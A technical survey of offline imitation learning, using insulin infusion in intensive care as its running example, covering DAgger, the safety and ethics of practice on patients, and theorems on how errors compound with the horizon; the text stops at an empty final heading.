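# Offline imitation learning where practice is unsafe, costly or unethical

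## What offline imitation learning is and why practice is often ruled out

Offline imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to make a series of decisions from recordings of experts. While it learns, the system takes no action in the world and has no access to the experts. Researchers use it in medicine, robotics and driving, where a half-trained system learning by trial and error could injure people, break equipment or breach the rules on research with patients. The basic problem is still unsolved. *Towards Offline Imitation Learning* (Agrawal, 2026) lists the central challenges as learning from few recordings, coping with changed conditions and learning from demonstrators of uneven skill.

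An imitation learning system learns a policy, which is a rule that maps what the system observes to what it does. The policy is usually a neural network. A demonstration is a recording of an expert's observations and actions during a task. The horizon, written H, is the number of decisions in one run of the task.

### A worked example: the insulin drip

Patients in intensive care often develop high blood sugar, whether or not they have diabetes, and hospitals treat it with a continuous infusion of insulin into a vein. A nurse measures the patient's blood glucose, then leaves the infusion alone, stops it, or changes its rate. *Associations between bolus infusion of hydrocortisone, glycemic variability and insulin infusion rate* describes a Dutch unit where nurses followed a flow chart. They started insulin when glucose rose above 144 mg/dL, and stopped it and gave sugar when glucose fell below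 63 mg/dL. Because the unit's data system automatically stored every glucose level and infusion rate, this routine care also produced demonstrations that imitation learning could use.

Frost and Harris (2026), in *Insulin4RL*, turned such records into a training set of 376,310 decisions from 13,652 infusion episodes in 12,209 patients, so the average horizon is about 28 decisions. Each blood glucose measurement marks a decision point. The observation is up to 400 events from the patient's previous seven days, covering laboratory results, drugs and vital signs. The action is the clinician's choice around that measurement to maintain the drip, stop it or change it, with the size of any change given in units of insulin per hour.

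The simplest way to learn from these pairs is behaviour cloning, which treats the problem as ordinary prediction. The policy gives action a in situation s a probability π(a | s). Training adjusts the network to maximise the average of log π(a | s) over the recorded pairs, so that the clinicians' actual choices get as much probability as the network can give them. On patients held back from training, Frost and Harris's clone scored 0.942 at identifying when clinicians stopped the drip and 0.824 at identifying when they left it alone, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Its doses differed from the clinicians' by 0.611 units per hour on average, a little more than the smallest step on its dose scale.

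Those figures are validation error, the policy's prediction error on recordings it did not train on. They come from open-loop testing, in which the policy's predictions are not acted on and every prediction starts from a situation that a clinician brought about. In closed-loop testing, the policy's choices affect the situations it faces next, and it can perform worse. If it sets the insulin rate slightly too high, for example, the patient's glucose at the next measurement is lower than a nurse would have allowed, and more insulin is still running. Nurses rarely allow that combination, so the recordings contain few examples of it, and the policy's next choice is less reliable.

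Researchers use the term covariate shift for this mismatch between the situations in the recordings and those the learned policy meets when it acts. Behaviour cloning minimises the average error in situations that experts produce, but the patient's outcome depends on the average error in those the learned policy produces. Compounding error occurs when each mistake leads to a less familiar situation and so to further mistakes. The danger is greatest outside the support of the data, which is the set of situations and actions that the recordings cover.

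The experts in the recordings may also differ in what they aim for. For *Variability in Intravenous Insulin Infusion Management in Italian Intensive Care Units*, Pujia, Neri and colleagues (2026) surveyed 128 intensive care nurses and nurse coordinators. Although 93% reported a standard protocol, about 30% aimed for a blood glucose of 90–140 mg/dL and 17% for 140–200 mg/dL. A clone trained on data from several such units would learn an average of their habits, which may not suit any single patient.

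### The strictly batch condition

*Strictly Batch Imitation Learning by Energy-based Distribution Matching* (Jarrett, Bica and van der Schaar, 2020) defines the setting precisely. The learner has only demonstrations, with no rewards, no knowledge of how the environment responds to actions, and no further interaction with it.

A reward is a number that scores each step or outcome. It is often missing because nobody can honestly write one down. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, point out that specifying reward and safety cost at every moment can be difficult. For the drip, somebody would have to decide how many hours at 200 mg/dL are as bad as one hour at 60.

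Behaviour cloning meets the strictly batch condition without modification, but Jarrett and colleagues object that it wastes information. The recordings show what nurses do when a patient's glucose is 60 mg/dL, and also that nurses seldom let it fall that low. The second fact is information about the occupancy distribution, which describes how often a policy visits each pair of situation and action. A cloned policy could match the nurses' choices fairly well and still visit dangerous glucose levels far more often than they do, because the training objective does not account for how often the policy reaches those levels.

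Offline reinforcement learning also works from fixed recordings, but the recordings include rewards and the aim is to do better than the people in them. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, say the core difficulty is answering "what if" questions about actions that the data do not contain. For example, Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, trained an insulin policy on the records of 5,228 heart surgery patients. In the test cases where the policy and clinicians disagreed most, the clinicians had given 5.9 units on average and the policy recommended 1.8. No record shows what would have happened to those patients at the lower doses, so the team relied on specialists' opinions and on off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well a new policy would do from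 data recorded under another one.

Imitation avoids most of these questions because it tries to do what the clinicians did, without accounting for whether they were right. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) describes a hypothetical medical community that prescribes statins on cholesterol levels alone. A policy that copied those doctors perfectly would ignore heart attacks, because the copying objective contains no term for them. The case for imitation is therefore strongest where experts are known to be good and weakest where they are unsure what works, which is close to the situation with glucose control in intensive care.

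Learning with a simulator relaxes a different part of the condition by letting the learner practise as much as it likes on a model of the world. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, built a model of how glucose responds to treatment from the records of 12,981 hospital patients and let a dosing policy practise on it. On test patients, the model's glucose predictions were off by 2.13 mmol/L on average, while the target range spans only 3.9 to 10.0. A policy can learn to exploit such a model's mistakes, and a model fitted to records is least reliable for doses clinicians never gave. Wang and colleagues partly guarded against this by also training the policy to stay near the clinicians' doses.

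### DAgger, the remedy that needs practice

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced a well-known solution to covariate shift, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

1. The expert performs the task, and the situations and actions go into a dataset.
2. Supervised learning produces a first policy from that dataset.
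3. The policy runs the task, and the system records the situations it reaches. In early rounds the expert may take some of the decisions, so that a poor policy does not spend all its time in hopeless positions.
4. The expert labels each of those situations with the action that he or she would have taken.
5. The new pairs join the old ones, and training starts again on the whole dataset. Steps 3 to 5 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the policy that does best in validation is the result.

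The labels from step 4 show the learner how to recover from its own errors. Expert recordings rarely show this because experts rarely make those errors. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off a track that floats in space. With behaviour cloning, recording more laps by the human expert did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly identical. With DAgger, which added about 1,000 labelled situations per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often left Mario stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped from some distance away and so never demonstrated how to get free. Ross and colleagues also proved a bound on how DAgger's errors grow with the horizon.

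A fall does no harm in a racing game, because the program puts the kart back in the middle of the track. With the insulin drip, step 3 would mean letting an inexpert policy push real patients into low blood sugar so that a nurse could then say what to do about it. In principle, nurses could do step 4 without step 3 by labelling invented cases on paper. But someone would first have to know which cases the policy would bring about, and that takes either practice or a good model of the patient. Jarrett and colleagues therefore treat remedies that require querying the demonstrator or interacting with the environment as infeasible in the strictly batch setting.

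### Safety

Insulin treatment shows that a plausible dosing rule can do serious harm. For some years, many intensive care specialists favoured strict glucose control because early randomised trials had found benefits. The NICE-SUGAR trial then compared intensive insulin therapy with looser control in 6,104 critically ill patients. *The impact of early hypoglycemia and blood glucose variability on outcome* reports that 27.5% of the intensive group had died after 90 days, compared with 24.9% of the other group.

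The most likely mechanism is low blood sugar. *Dysglycemia in the critically ill patient* reports that in the NICE-SUGAR trial, 23.5% of patients with no episode of low blood sugar died, compared with 28.5% after a moderate episode and 35.4% after a severe one. Sicker patients are also more prone to such episodes, so these figures overstate how many deaths the episodes caused. Still, strict control makes episodes more common. *Nurse-led implementation of an insulin-infusion protocol in a general intensive care unit* reports that when one unit trained all its nurses in a strict insulin algorithm, glucose control improved but severe low blood sugar became more common.

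Experienced clinicians chose those doses believing they would help, but a system that learns by trial and error must sometimes try actions that nobody has reason to think best, to find out what they do. NICE-SUGAR needed thousands of patients to detect a difference of 2.6 percentage points in deaths, so a policy practising on a few dozen patients could do comparable damage without anyone being able to tell.

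### Cost

Live experience is slow to collect. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a dosing system in three Chinese hospitals. Over about eleven months, the researchers screened 305 people and enrolled 149, and the system issued 760 recommendations. Frost and Harris's archive contains roughly 500 times as many decisions, and a laptop assembled it in under 15 minutes.

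Practice can also take a lot of expert time. DAgger needed about 15,000 labelled situations before the kart stopped falling. Insulin dosing might need more or fewer, but at one decision an hour, 15,000 decisions would take 625 patient-days, and a clinician would have to judge each one. Intensive care units already often fall short of hourly glucose checks. Guidelines suggest checking at least hourly while glucose is unstable, but only 32% of respondents to Pujia and colleagues' survey reported hourly checks, and the median interval was two hours. Short staffing is a possible explanation, but the survey did not measure workload.

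In robotics, cost often matters more than danger. Levine and colleagues think that trial and error may be quite feasible for a robot arm learning a single skill. It becomes expensive when a robot must handle many tasks and settings. A robot that cooks in people's homes, for example, would need a great deal of practice at each task and in many different kitchens. Wear and breakage add to the cost, as does paying someone to reset the scene after every attempt.

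### Ethics and law

The Declaration of Helsinki is the global reference for medical research with human participants. The World Medical Association announced the current text in *Revised Declaration of Helsinki adopted by the global medical community* (2024). The declaration requires researchers to submit a protocol to an independent ethics committee before they begin, and to obtain participants' free and informed consent. Many intensive care patients are unconscious, so a legally authorised representative decides for them.

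The declaration is a statement of professional ethics, and national law makes such duties legally binding. In the United States, Part 812 of the federal device regulations covers investigational devices, which can include software that sets a drug dose. If the device poses a significant risk, the sponsor needs approval from both the Food and Drug Administration and an institutional review board, the American form of ethics committee, before the study starts. For experiments on animals, European Union Directive 2010/63 requires each project to be authorised after an evaluation that weighs the expected harm to the animals against the expected benefit.

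Trial and error fits these procedures badly because a protocol describes the intervention in advance, and a policy that changes after every patient is a different intervention each time. Adaptive trials exist, but they typically shift patients among treatments already listed in the protocol.

Research on existing records faces much lighter ethical requirements. Frost and Harris needed no additional ethics approval because their source data contained no patient identities. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, studied 36,570 hospital stays; their review board approved the project and waived consent. Golivand Darvishvand, Skinner and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO*, used the records of 78 children on ECMO, a form of life support in which a machine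 takes over from the heart or lungs. But they described active interaction with such patients as "ethically and practically impossible".

It is unethical to let a learner that starts out incompetent practise on intensive care patients, but some experiments in intensive care are allowed, such as the NICE-SUGAR trial. Ethics committees approve randomised trials when informed doctors disagree about which treatment is better, but doctors don't disagree about whether a trained nurse or an untrained network would give better care.

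Records can also omit the actions that a policy is meant to imitate. The ECMO data did not include the clinicians' actions, so Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues inferred them from changes in the measurements. They treated a rise of more than 25 mmHg in the oxygen level of arterial blood within an hour as a decision to increase it. But a child whose lungs were recovering could show the same rise without anyone adjusting the machine, and the policy would then learn to imitate an action that no clinician took.

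### Degrees of permitted interaction

Few fields forbid all contact between a policy and the world. They allow it by degrees, and the degrees reveal different things.

At one end of the range, the policy has no interaction with patients. Desman and colleagues' policy never dosed a patient; specialists reviewed its recommendations for 20 past cases. Next is a simulator, which allows unlimited practice, but only on a model. Surgical robots can also practice on tissue from dead animals and then on live animals, two stages with no close equivalent in use here for insulin dosing. Dead tissue does not bleed or breathe, so suturing it well is an easier test than an operation.

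The next stage is supervised use on people, where a clinician can refuse each action. Wang and colleagues took one system through most of these stages. After it had practised on the patient model, they compared its doses with those of doctors on past cases, ran it prospectively inside a hospital's information system, and then used it to treat 16 patients with type 2 diabetes. The patients' average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and none had severe low blood sugar. But the trial had no comparison group, and patients admitted for poor glucose control would probably have improved under ordinary care too.

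Ying and colleagues, from the same group of hospitals, addressed that problem with a randomised trial that assigned patients to either the system or senior physicians for five days. Patients in the system's group spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range, against 73.6% in the physicians' group. The plausible range for the difference ran from 2.7 points worse to 8.0 points better, so the system met the preset standard of being less than six points worse. The trial covered ward patients on insulin injections and excluded people with severe heart, liver or kidney disease, so it gives little direct support to a policy that would control a drip in intensive care. The trial's system was also trained using rewards and practice on a learned patient model, so its success is not evidence for pure imitation.

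### Does offline training only postpone the risk?

A sceptic can argue that offline training only moves the danger from the laboratory to the hospital ward. The policy gets its first real practice when it is first used, and covariate shift is still uncorrected at that point.

The objection is partly correct. Recordings can't show how a policy behaves in situations that only the policy would create, and the first closed-loop test does carry a risk that DAgger would have found earlier. But that risk is smaller and easier to control than the risk of learning by trial and error, which exposes people to a long series of policies, most of them bad, and to actions chosen to gather information. After offline training, people face only one finished policy, which others can inspect beforehand and withdraw if it fails. Levine and colleagues make the same distinction, writing that using even a fully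 trained policy on a patient is a difficult prospect for clinicians, while using a partly trained one is "out of the question".

Designers can also limit the situations in which the policy acts. Lee and colleagues sorted patients' conditions into 60 states. Their policy for a common heart and lung drug left the decision to clinicians in 36 states, recommended what most clinicians already did in 22, and departed clearly from usual practice in two. A first test of such a policy would try something new on patients only in those two states.

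Human supervision reduces the risk further, but it makes it harder to tell how the system being tested would perform alone. In a pilot of a bedside insulin protocol called STAR, nurses overrode 23 of 194 recommendations and lowered the insulin rate in 15 of those cases, according to *Second pilot trials of the STAR-Liege protocol for tight glycemic control*. The glucose results therefore reflect both the protocol and the nurses' changes. Ying and colleagues' trial is more informative about the system's own performance because physicians accepted 752 of the 760 recommendations.

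Overrides can also serve as training data. Each one is an expert's label on a situation that the system helped to bring about, which is what step 4 of DAgger collects. A hospital that recorded overrides and retrained the policy between trials would be running DAgger very slowly. The method would no longer be strictly offline, but a person would supervise every action and each round would begin only after a new review.

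## What proofs say about how errors grow without practice

A policy with low validation error can still do badly in use, and several theorems put bounds on its loss. An upper bound guarantees that the loss stays below a certain amount in every problem that meets the theorem's assumptions. A lower bound shows that in at least one such problem, every method of a given kind has at least a certain loss. Depending on the assumptions, the loss from learning without practice can grow linearly, quadratically or exponentially with the horizon H.

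### The quadratic bound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proved the classical bound for behaviour cloning. If each decision carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the cloned policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations the expert meets, then over a run of H decisions the clone's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most H²ε.

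The proof splits each run at the clone's first disagreement with the expert. Until then, the clone has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in the expert's situations, where its average error rate is ε. The chance of any disagreement over H decisions is therefore at most Hε. After a disagreement, the clone may be in a situation that no recording covers, so the proof assumes the maximum loss of 1 at every remaining step, which adds at most H. Multiplying the two bounds gives an expected added loss of at most H²ε.

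With H = 200 and ε = 0.001, the chance of a disagreement is at most 0.2 and the damage is at most 200, so the expected damage is at most 40. In open-loop testing, the same policy would average 0.2 mistakes per run.

Losses of this order occur in constructed examples. Ross and colleagues cite one by Kääriäinen, in which a policy predicts a sequence one item at a time, each from the item before. When the policy works from its own output, one slip makes the later items wrong until another slip cancels it. For H = 200 and ε = 0.001, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 18 mistakes per sequence.

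Errors grow less in short tasks. If a clone disagreed with clinicians on 1% of the 28 decisions in an average insulin episode, the bound would be 7.8 mistakes out of a possible 28. That is still 28 times the 0.28 mistakes per episode that open-loop testing would show.

### Recoverability

The quadratic bound allows a single mistake to ruin the rest of the run. In many tasks, an expert who took over after the mistake could put things right. The recoverability parameter μ measures how fully. It is the largest increase in expected total cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert makes every later decision:

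μ = max [ Q(s, a) − Q(s, expert's action) ]

Here Q(s, a) is the expected cost of taking action a in situation s and following the expert from then on, and the maximum runs over all situations, actions and time steps. In the kart game, μ is small because a fall does no lasting harm. For an insulin drip, a rate slightly too high does little damage if a nurse corrects it at the next measurement. But no later decision can undo an overdose that causes brain damage, so μ could be as large as the whole remaining horizon. Since μ depends on the worst available action, a hard limit on dose changes can lower it.

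Ross and colleagues proved that a policy's extra cost is at most μHε, where ε is now its error rate in the situations it reaches itself. The proof starts with a run controlled entirely by the expert and gives the learner one more decision at a time, with the expert taking over afterwards. Each added decision changes the cost only if the learner and expert disagree there, which happens with average probability ε, and a disagreement adds at most μ. After H such changes, the learner controls the whole run, and the total extra cost is at most μHε. With μ = 2, H = 200 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.4 instead of 40.

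The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of practice, because ε stands for different quantities in the two bounds. In H²ε, it is the error rate in the expert's situations, which researchers can estimate from recordings held back from training. In μHε, it is the error rate in the learner's own situations, which they can measure only by letting the learner act. A clone might be wrong 0.1% of the time in the expert's situations and 10% of the time in its own. Then μHε is also 40. So an offline policy can still do badly on a task where an expert could easily recover from mistakes, because the clone may keep making them instead of correcting them.

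DAgger reduces error in the situations the learner itself reaches, but its guarantee requires a number of training rounds roughly proportional to μH, which would mean hundreds in this example. The proof also assumes a bowl-shaped error surface, which neural networks generally lack. The kart stopped falling after 15 rounds, so practice can work much faster than the theorem guarantees.

### How logarithmic loss removes a factor of H

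Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that part of the difference between H²ε and μHε came from the method of analysis. For more than a decade, the whole difference had seemed to result from learning offline.

These bounds depend on the number of recorded runs, n, instead of a given error rate. Let R be the largest total reward a run can earn, and |Π| the number of policies that training could return. If each of the H decisions in a run can earn up to 1, R equals H. For a deterministic expert, who always does the same thing in the same situation, the classical analysis limits the loss of reward to about RH log|Π|/n. Foster and colleagues' bound for behaviour cloning with logarithmic loss, the objective used in the insulin example, is about R log|Π|/n.

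Suppose there are 1,000 recordings of 200 decisions each and the logarithmic term is 10. Without constants, the classical bound is 400, which is uninformative because no run can lose more than 200. The new bound is 2, or 16 with the published constant of 8.

The improvement comes from treating each run as a whole. Adding up log π(a | s) over a recording gives the log-probability of the entire run, apart from an environment term that is the same for every policy. Training therefore selects the policy that makes the complete recordings most likely. Standard statistical theory bounds the distance between the clone's distribution of runs and the expert's, and the bound does not contain H.

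For a deterministic expert, this distance also bounds the probability that the clone and the expert disagree anywhere in a run. That probability is the same whichever of them is in control, because their runs are identical until the first disagreement, so the calculation doesn't need to account for covariate shift. A run with a disagreement loses at most R, so the expected loss is at most R times the probability of a disagreement.

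The classical analysis bounds the average error per decision, ε, then multiplies it by H, the number of decisions in a run, to get an upper bound on the chance of any error in the run. This overestimates the chance if the errors are concentrated in a few bad runs. The H²ε bound remains correct for a given ε, but Foster and colleagues show that training can make the chance of any error much smaller than the classical calculation gives.

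Minimizing the number of mismatched actions gives a similar guarantee if training finds a policy that matches every recorded action. If the policy falls slightly short, the remaining error can reduce performance H times as much as it would under logarithmic loss. This difference matters in practice because training rarely reaches a perfect fit.

The result also depends on sharing parameters across time steps. When one network makes every decision, all the steps of a recording help to fit the same parameters. If each step has its own rule, log|Π| grows in proportion to H, which restores the factor of H that the result had removed. Nearly all practical systems use one network for every step.

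### Why practice then brings no general gain

Foster and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound. They built a problem with two situations, two actions, two candidate policies and μ = 1, in which any learner loses at least a constant times H/n. The bound applies to offline methods and to those that practise and question the expert, so no interactive method can improve on the logarithmic-loss guarantee for every policy class.

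Practice can still help in particular problems. When a policy has separate rules for each step, DAgger keeps its advantage if μ is small. Foster and colleagues construct another example with only two decisions, where the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern and a good second action can repair a poor first one. An offline learner needs enough recordings to copy the pattern, but an interactive learner can choose a crude first action, ask the expert what to do next, and learn the repair from a few runs.

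Exploration can also help. In a third example, the learner could find out which of two possible experts it is copying by visiting one situation, but neither expert ever goes there. Recordings therefore lack this information, and DAgger misses it too because it does not seek out informative situations.

The guarantee assumes that the policy class contains the expert's own rule, which is a strong assumption when the expert is human. A nurse may lower the drip partly because a patient looks clammy, and if the record omits that information, no function of the recorded measurements can reproduce the nurse's rule. Foster and colleagues can keep a horizon-free bound when the class lacks the expert's exact rule, but only if some policy in it comes close to the expert by a strict measure over whole runs. If closeness is measured by average disagreement per decision, which is a weaker measure, the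 factor of H can return for cloning trained by counting mismatches.

Human experts are also inconsistent. If the expert acts partly at random, the guarantee weakens to about H√(log|Π|/n) when every decision earns a reward. In the example with 1,000 recordings, the figure rises from 2 to 20. In general, practice doesn't remove this penalty either. The rate improves if no single action, good or bad, changes the outcome much. Pujia and colleagues' survey found that intensive care nurses aimed for different glucose ranges, so insulin records probably resemble the inconsistent case more than the deterministic one.

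### Tests with Walker2d and Atari

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by cloning neural networks that already performed the tasks. In Walker2d, the policy makes a simulated stick figure walk by setting six continuous values at each step to control its joints. In the Atari game Beamrider, the policy sees the screen and chooses among nine actions. They made the experts deterministic, gave each clone the same network design as its expert, and varied the horizon from 50 to 500. They also rescaled the rewards so that longer runs did not count for more.

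As the horizon grew, the loss stayed about the same in Walker2d and fell slightly in Beamrider. Longer runs contain more decisions to learn from, which may explain the fall.

In two other tasks, results did worsen at longer horizons. Performance fell slightly in a driving game with obstacles, and the loss clearly rose in a task that required a language model to close brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute the rise in loss to longer bracket sequences needing a more complex policy, which makes log|Π| grow with H. A measure based on the size of the expert network's weights supported that explanation.

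These tests show that long horizons need not cause large losses when the theorem's conditions hold. The conditions held by design, at least for Walker2d and Beamrider, because the clone's network could represent the expert exactly. The results are weaker evidence about copying people.

### Exponential growth with continuous actions

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reached a much less reassuring result for actions that can take any value in a range, such as a steering angle or a motor force. They assumed conditions that seem favourable to the learner: the expert is deterministic, small changes in the situation lead to small changes in the expert's action, and the system is stable.

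Stability here means that the effect of a disturbance shrinks by at least a fixed proportion over time. Simchowitz and colleagues required stability both when the expert is in control and when nobody is in control. Even so, they constructed a family of problems in which every offline method that returns a simple policy can have an error of at least a constant times 1.05^H ε, where H is the number of steps and ε is the typical size of the error in situations the expert encounters. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200. The error stops growing at a ceiling that depends on how steeply and sharply the policy can respond to changes.

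A simple policy here depends only on the current situation and responds smoothly to it. It may add random noise, as long as the noise does not depend on the situation. The theorem restricts the policy that a method returns, so it covers offline reinforcement learning as well as behaviour cloning, and knowing the reward does not help.

Exponential growth is hard to spot early, even when it is faster than the 5% a step in this bound. An error of 0.001 that grows by 10% a step is still below 0.12 after 50 steps, so a 50-step test would make the policy look safe. But the error passes 1 at step 73 and reaches about 13.8 after 100. Halving the initial error with better training data would delay the same failure by only about seven steps.

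### Two systems that the recordings cannot tell apart

The proof uses two systems that look identical in the recordings but need opposite corrections. With one choice of the paper's constants, the situation is two numbers, x and y, and the policy chooses two actions, u and v. The systems change at each step as follows.

| | Next x | Next y |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 1.4x + 0.6y + u | −0.6x + 0.2y + v |
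| System B | −0.9x + 0.6y + u | 0.2y + v |

In these recordings, x is always zero. Both experts then choose u = −0.6y and v = 0, which keeps x at zero while y shrinks by 80% a step. The learner cannot tell from the data which system it faces.

The difference appears if a small error makes x nonzero. The expert for system A adds −1.4x to u, while the expert for system B adds 0.9x, and each correction removes the drift in one step. The learner has seen neither correction. Suppose it copies the −0.6y and responds to the drift by adding ax, for some number a. Each step then multiplies x by 1.4 + a in system A, or by a − 0.9 in system B.

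No value of a works for both systems. The correct value for A, −1.4, makes the drift in B more than double at every step, and the correct value for B does the same in A. Even the best compromise, a = −0.25, makes the drift grow by 15% a step in either system.

Doing nothing would be safe in both systems. In system A, the link between x and y brings a drift back to zero, but copying the expert's −0.6y removes half of that link. The learner therefore has to choose between imitating the expert accurately and keeping the unknown system stable.

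To ensure some drift, Simchowitz and colleagues start half of the runs in a separate region where the expert follows a complicated curve. A learner with finitely many recordings gets the curve slightly wrong, which pushes x away from zero. The expert always lands exactly on zero, so its recordings never include a correction. The smoothness condition means that the learner's policy responds almost in proportion to a very small drift, so a single number, a, describes its behaviour near zero.

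Simchowitz and colleagues proved a stronger result for systems that may be unstable when left alone. They constructed a family of such problems in which the error can double at every step, up to a fixed ceiling, whatever offline method the learner uses. This holds even for policies that have memory, respond abruptly or use elaborate randomness. No offline method can therefore guarantee success across all unstable systems, though it may still succeed on a particular one. The construction needs more variables as the horizon grows, about 43 for 100 steps.

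### Why the two results do not conflict

Foster and colleagues' theorem measures error differently from Simchowitz and colleagues'. Its measure depends on how often the clone's action differs from the expert's at all. When only a few actions are possible, a good clone can match the expert exactly almost every time.

With continuous actions, an exact match is usually impossible. A clone that steers at 2.01 degrees when the expert steers at 2.00 has failed to match the expert, although the difference may be harmless. In a simple case from Simchowitz and colleagues, a learner estimates a smooth curve from n exact points. Its average error can shrink in proportion to 1/n, but the chance that it is at least slightly wrong at a new point stays at 100%. Foster and colleagues' inequality still holds, but the distance it relies on never becomes small.

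A cloned policy with discrete actions can be right nearly always and still make an occasional serious mistake. When actions are continuous, the policy is almost always off by a small amount. Whether those small errors fade or grow depends on the system and on how the policy responds to them, which the usual squared error does not measure.

Rounding continuous actions to a fixed set of values is one possible way to make exact matches with the expert achievable. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) analyses this approach, including the rounding error. Drip rates already come in steps, so a policy could realistically match them exactly. But rounding creates small errors, and Simchowitz and colleagues' lower bound implies that these can also grow exponentially in the worst case.

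### Policies that escape the stable-system bound

In stable systems, Simchowitz and colleagues' construction fails if the policy can be more complex. They illustrate this with a system described by a single number, in which a drift grows either in the same direction or with its sign changing at every step. The learner does not know which. A policy that can vary with time can apply the correction for one case on odd steps and the correction for the other on even steps. The correction that matches the system reduces the drift to zero, where it stays.

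A policy with memory can work out the right correction from what happened after its last action. An abrupt policy can alternate between the two corrections according to the size of the drift. A random policy can toss a coin at each step, which removes the drift quickly in most runs but makes it very large in a few. In medicine, a low average error would not justify those rare large failures.

Simchowitz and colleagues also ran learned policies on their difficult stable system. Ordinary cloning with squared error did badly, and its error when run rose during training while its validation error fell. Diffusion policies, which draw actions at random from a learned distribution, did better. Action chunking, in which a policy carries out several actions before observing the system again, improved them further. Random actions caused larger errors at first but eventually had smaller errors than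 all the learned policies, because the system damped the disturbances.

A learner that knows how the system responds can also limit error growth by considering only policies that keep the system stable. That knowledge removes the uncertainty the two-system proof relies on. In practice, the learner needs an accurate model, and one fitted to the same narrow recordings could be wrong about the corrections that matter.

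Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved a theorem that supports the observation about chunking. If the system is stable when left alone and the chunks are long enough, the error in use is at most a constant multiple of the error on the expert's recordings, and the constant does not depend on the horizon. The proof also assumes that the learned policy is stable in the model of the system that its chunks imply. The guarantee requires the policy to carry out the whole chunk, not just its first action.

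Chunking works here because the system has time to damp an error before the policy reacts to it. Robot arms often meet the stability condition when the policy sends target positions and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them. A system that falls over without constant correction does not meet the condition.

Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, dropped the assumption that disturbances fade. Without it, a deviation can pass unchanged into the next situation and also alter the policy's action by the same amount. The deviation can then double at each step, for a worst case of 2^H ε over H steps. With chunks of k actions, a deviation at the start of a chunk affects all k actions and can become k + 1 times as large by the end. Over H/k chunks, the multiplier is at most about (k + 1)^(H/k),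 and the researchers proved that this bound cannot be improved in general.

This is an enormous improvement in theory, but it may not be enough. For 100 steps, chunks of 10 reduce the multiplier from about 10^30 to 26 billion. Chunks of 50 reduce it to about 2,600, but the robot would then act for half the task at a time without new observations. When each action is a position that the robot reaches almost at once, errors grow much more slowly, on the order of H²ε for single actions and H²ε/k for chunks.

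Lazzati and colleagues also proved the same upper bound for a policy that makes a new decision at every step but uses an observation from k steps earlier, so a policy can achieve this bound without making fewer decisions. Older observations help because the policy has had less time to drift from the expert before they are made.

In simulations of 90 object-handling tasks called Libero-90, policies acting on the current image succeeded 68.9% of the time, compared with 89.2% with chunking and 94.0% with delayed observations. In a harder simulated task, hanging up a tool, policies acting on the current image succeeded 28.0% of the time, compared with 75.2% with chunking and 51.6% with delayed observations. Choosing the delay at random at each step raised the success rate with delayed observations to 71.8% in the harder task, which suggests that chunking also benefits from combining several kinds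 of prediction.

Part of these gains may have nothing to do with compounding error, so they are not a clean test of the theorem. Human demonstrators often paused, for example before pulling a drawer open, and the current image alone does not show how long a pause has lasted. Chunked and delayed policies can reproduce such pauses better.

### Data that show how to recover

Better coverage in the recordings can also prevent errors from growing exponentially, even in systems that are unstable when left alone. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that ordinary behaviour cloning is enough if the expert's situations are sufficiently spread out, the expert keeps the system stable, the expert's and clone's policies are both smooth, and the clone's initial error is small. The clone's error in use then grows at most in proportion to H.

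"Spread out" means that, at every step after the start, the expert's situations have a probability density that changes gradually across some region, and nearly all of them lie well inside that region. The recordings then include small deviations in every direction, along with the expert's responses. In the two-system example, x would sometimes differ from zero, and the data would show whether the right correction was −1.4x or 0.9x.

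Skilled experts seldom stray far enough for their demonstrations to include corrections, so Zhang and colleagues propose disturbing the expert on purpose. The system adds a small random amount to each action but records the action the expert intended. The expert then has to respond to the results, which adds corrections to the data. Some runs must stay undisturbed, because the noise shifts the expert away from the usual path, and training only on disturbed runs can leave an error that more data will not remove.

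Under smoothness conditions, adding noise during data collection prevents errors from growing exponentially, without any practice by the learner. One round of data collection is enough, whereas DAgger needs repeated rounds. In simulations of HalfCheetah, a running figure, sufficiently large noise worked about as well as methods that collect data repeatedly. With a simulated humanoid, DAgger sometimes did worse than plain noise, partly because its early policies performed so poorly that the situations they reached were of little use.

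Small disturbances may be acceptable for a robot arm. With the insulin drip, they would mean adding random amounts to patients' doses so that nurses could correct the consequences. Patients would bear a risk for the sake of better training data, even though the learner never acts. The method also can't improve an existing archive. An archive may happen to contain useful variation, since patients arrive in different conditions and staff make mistakes, but nobody designed that variation to cover the errors a clone will make.

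### What worst-case bounds cannot tell a practitioner

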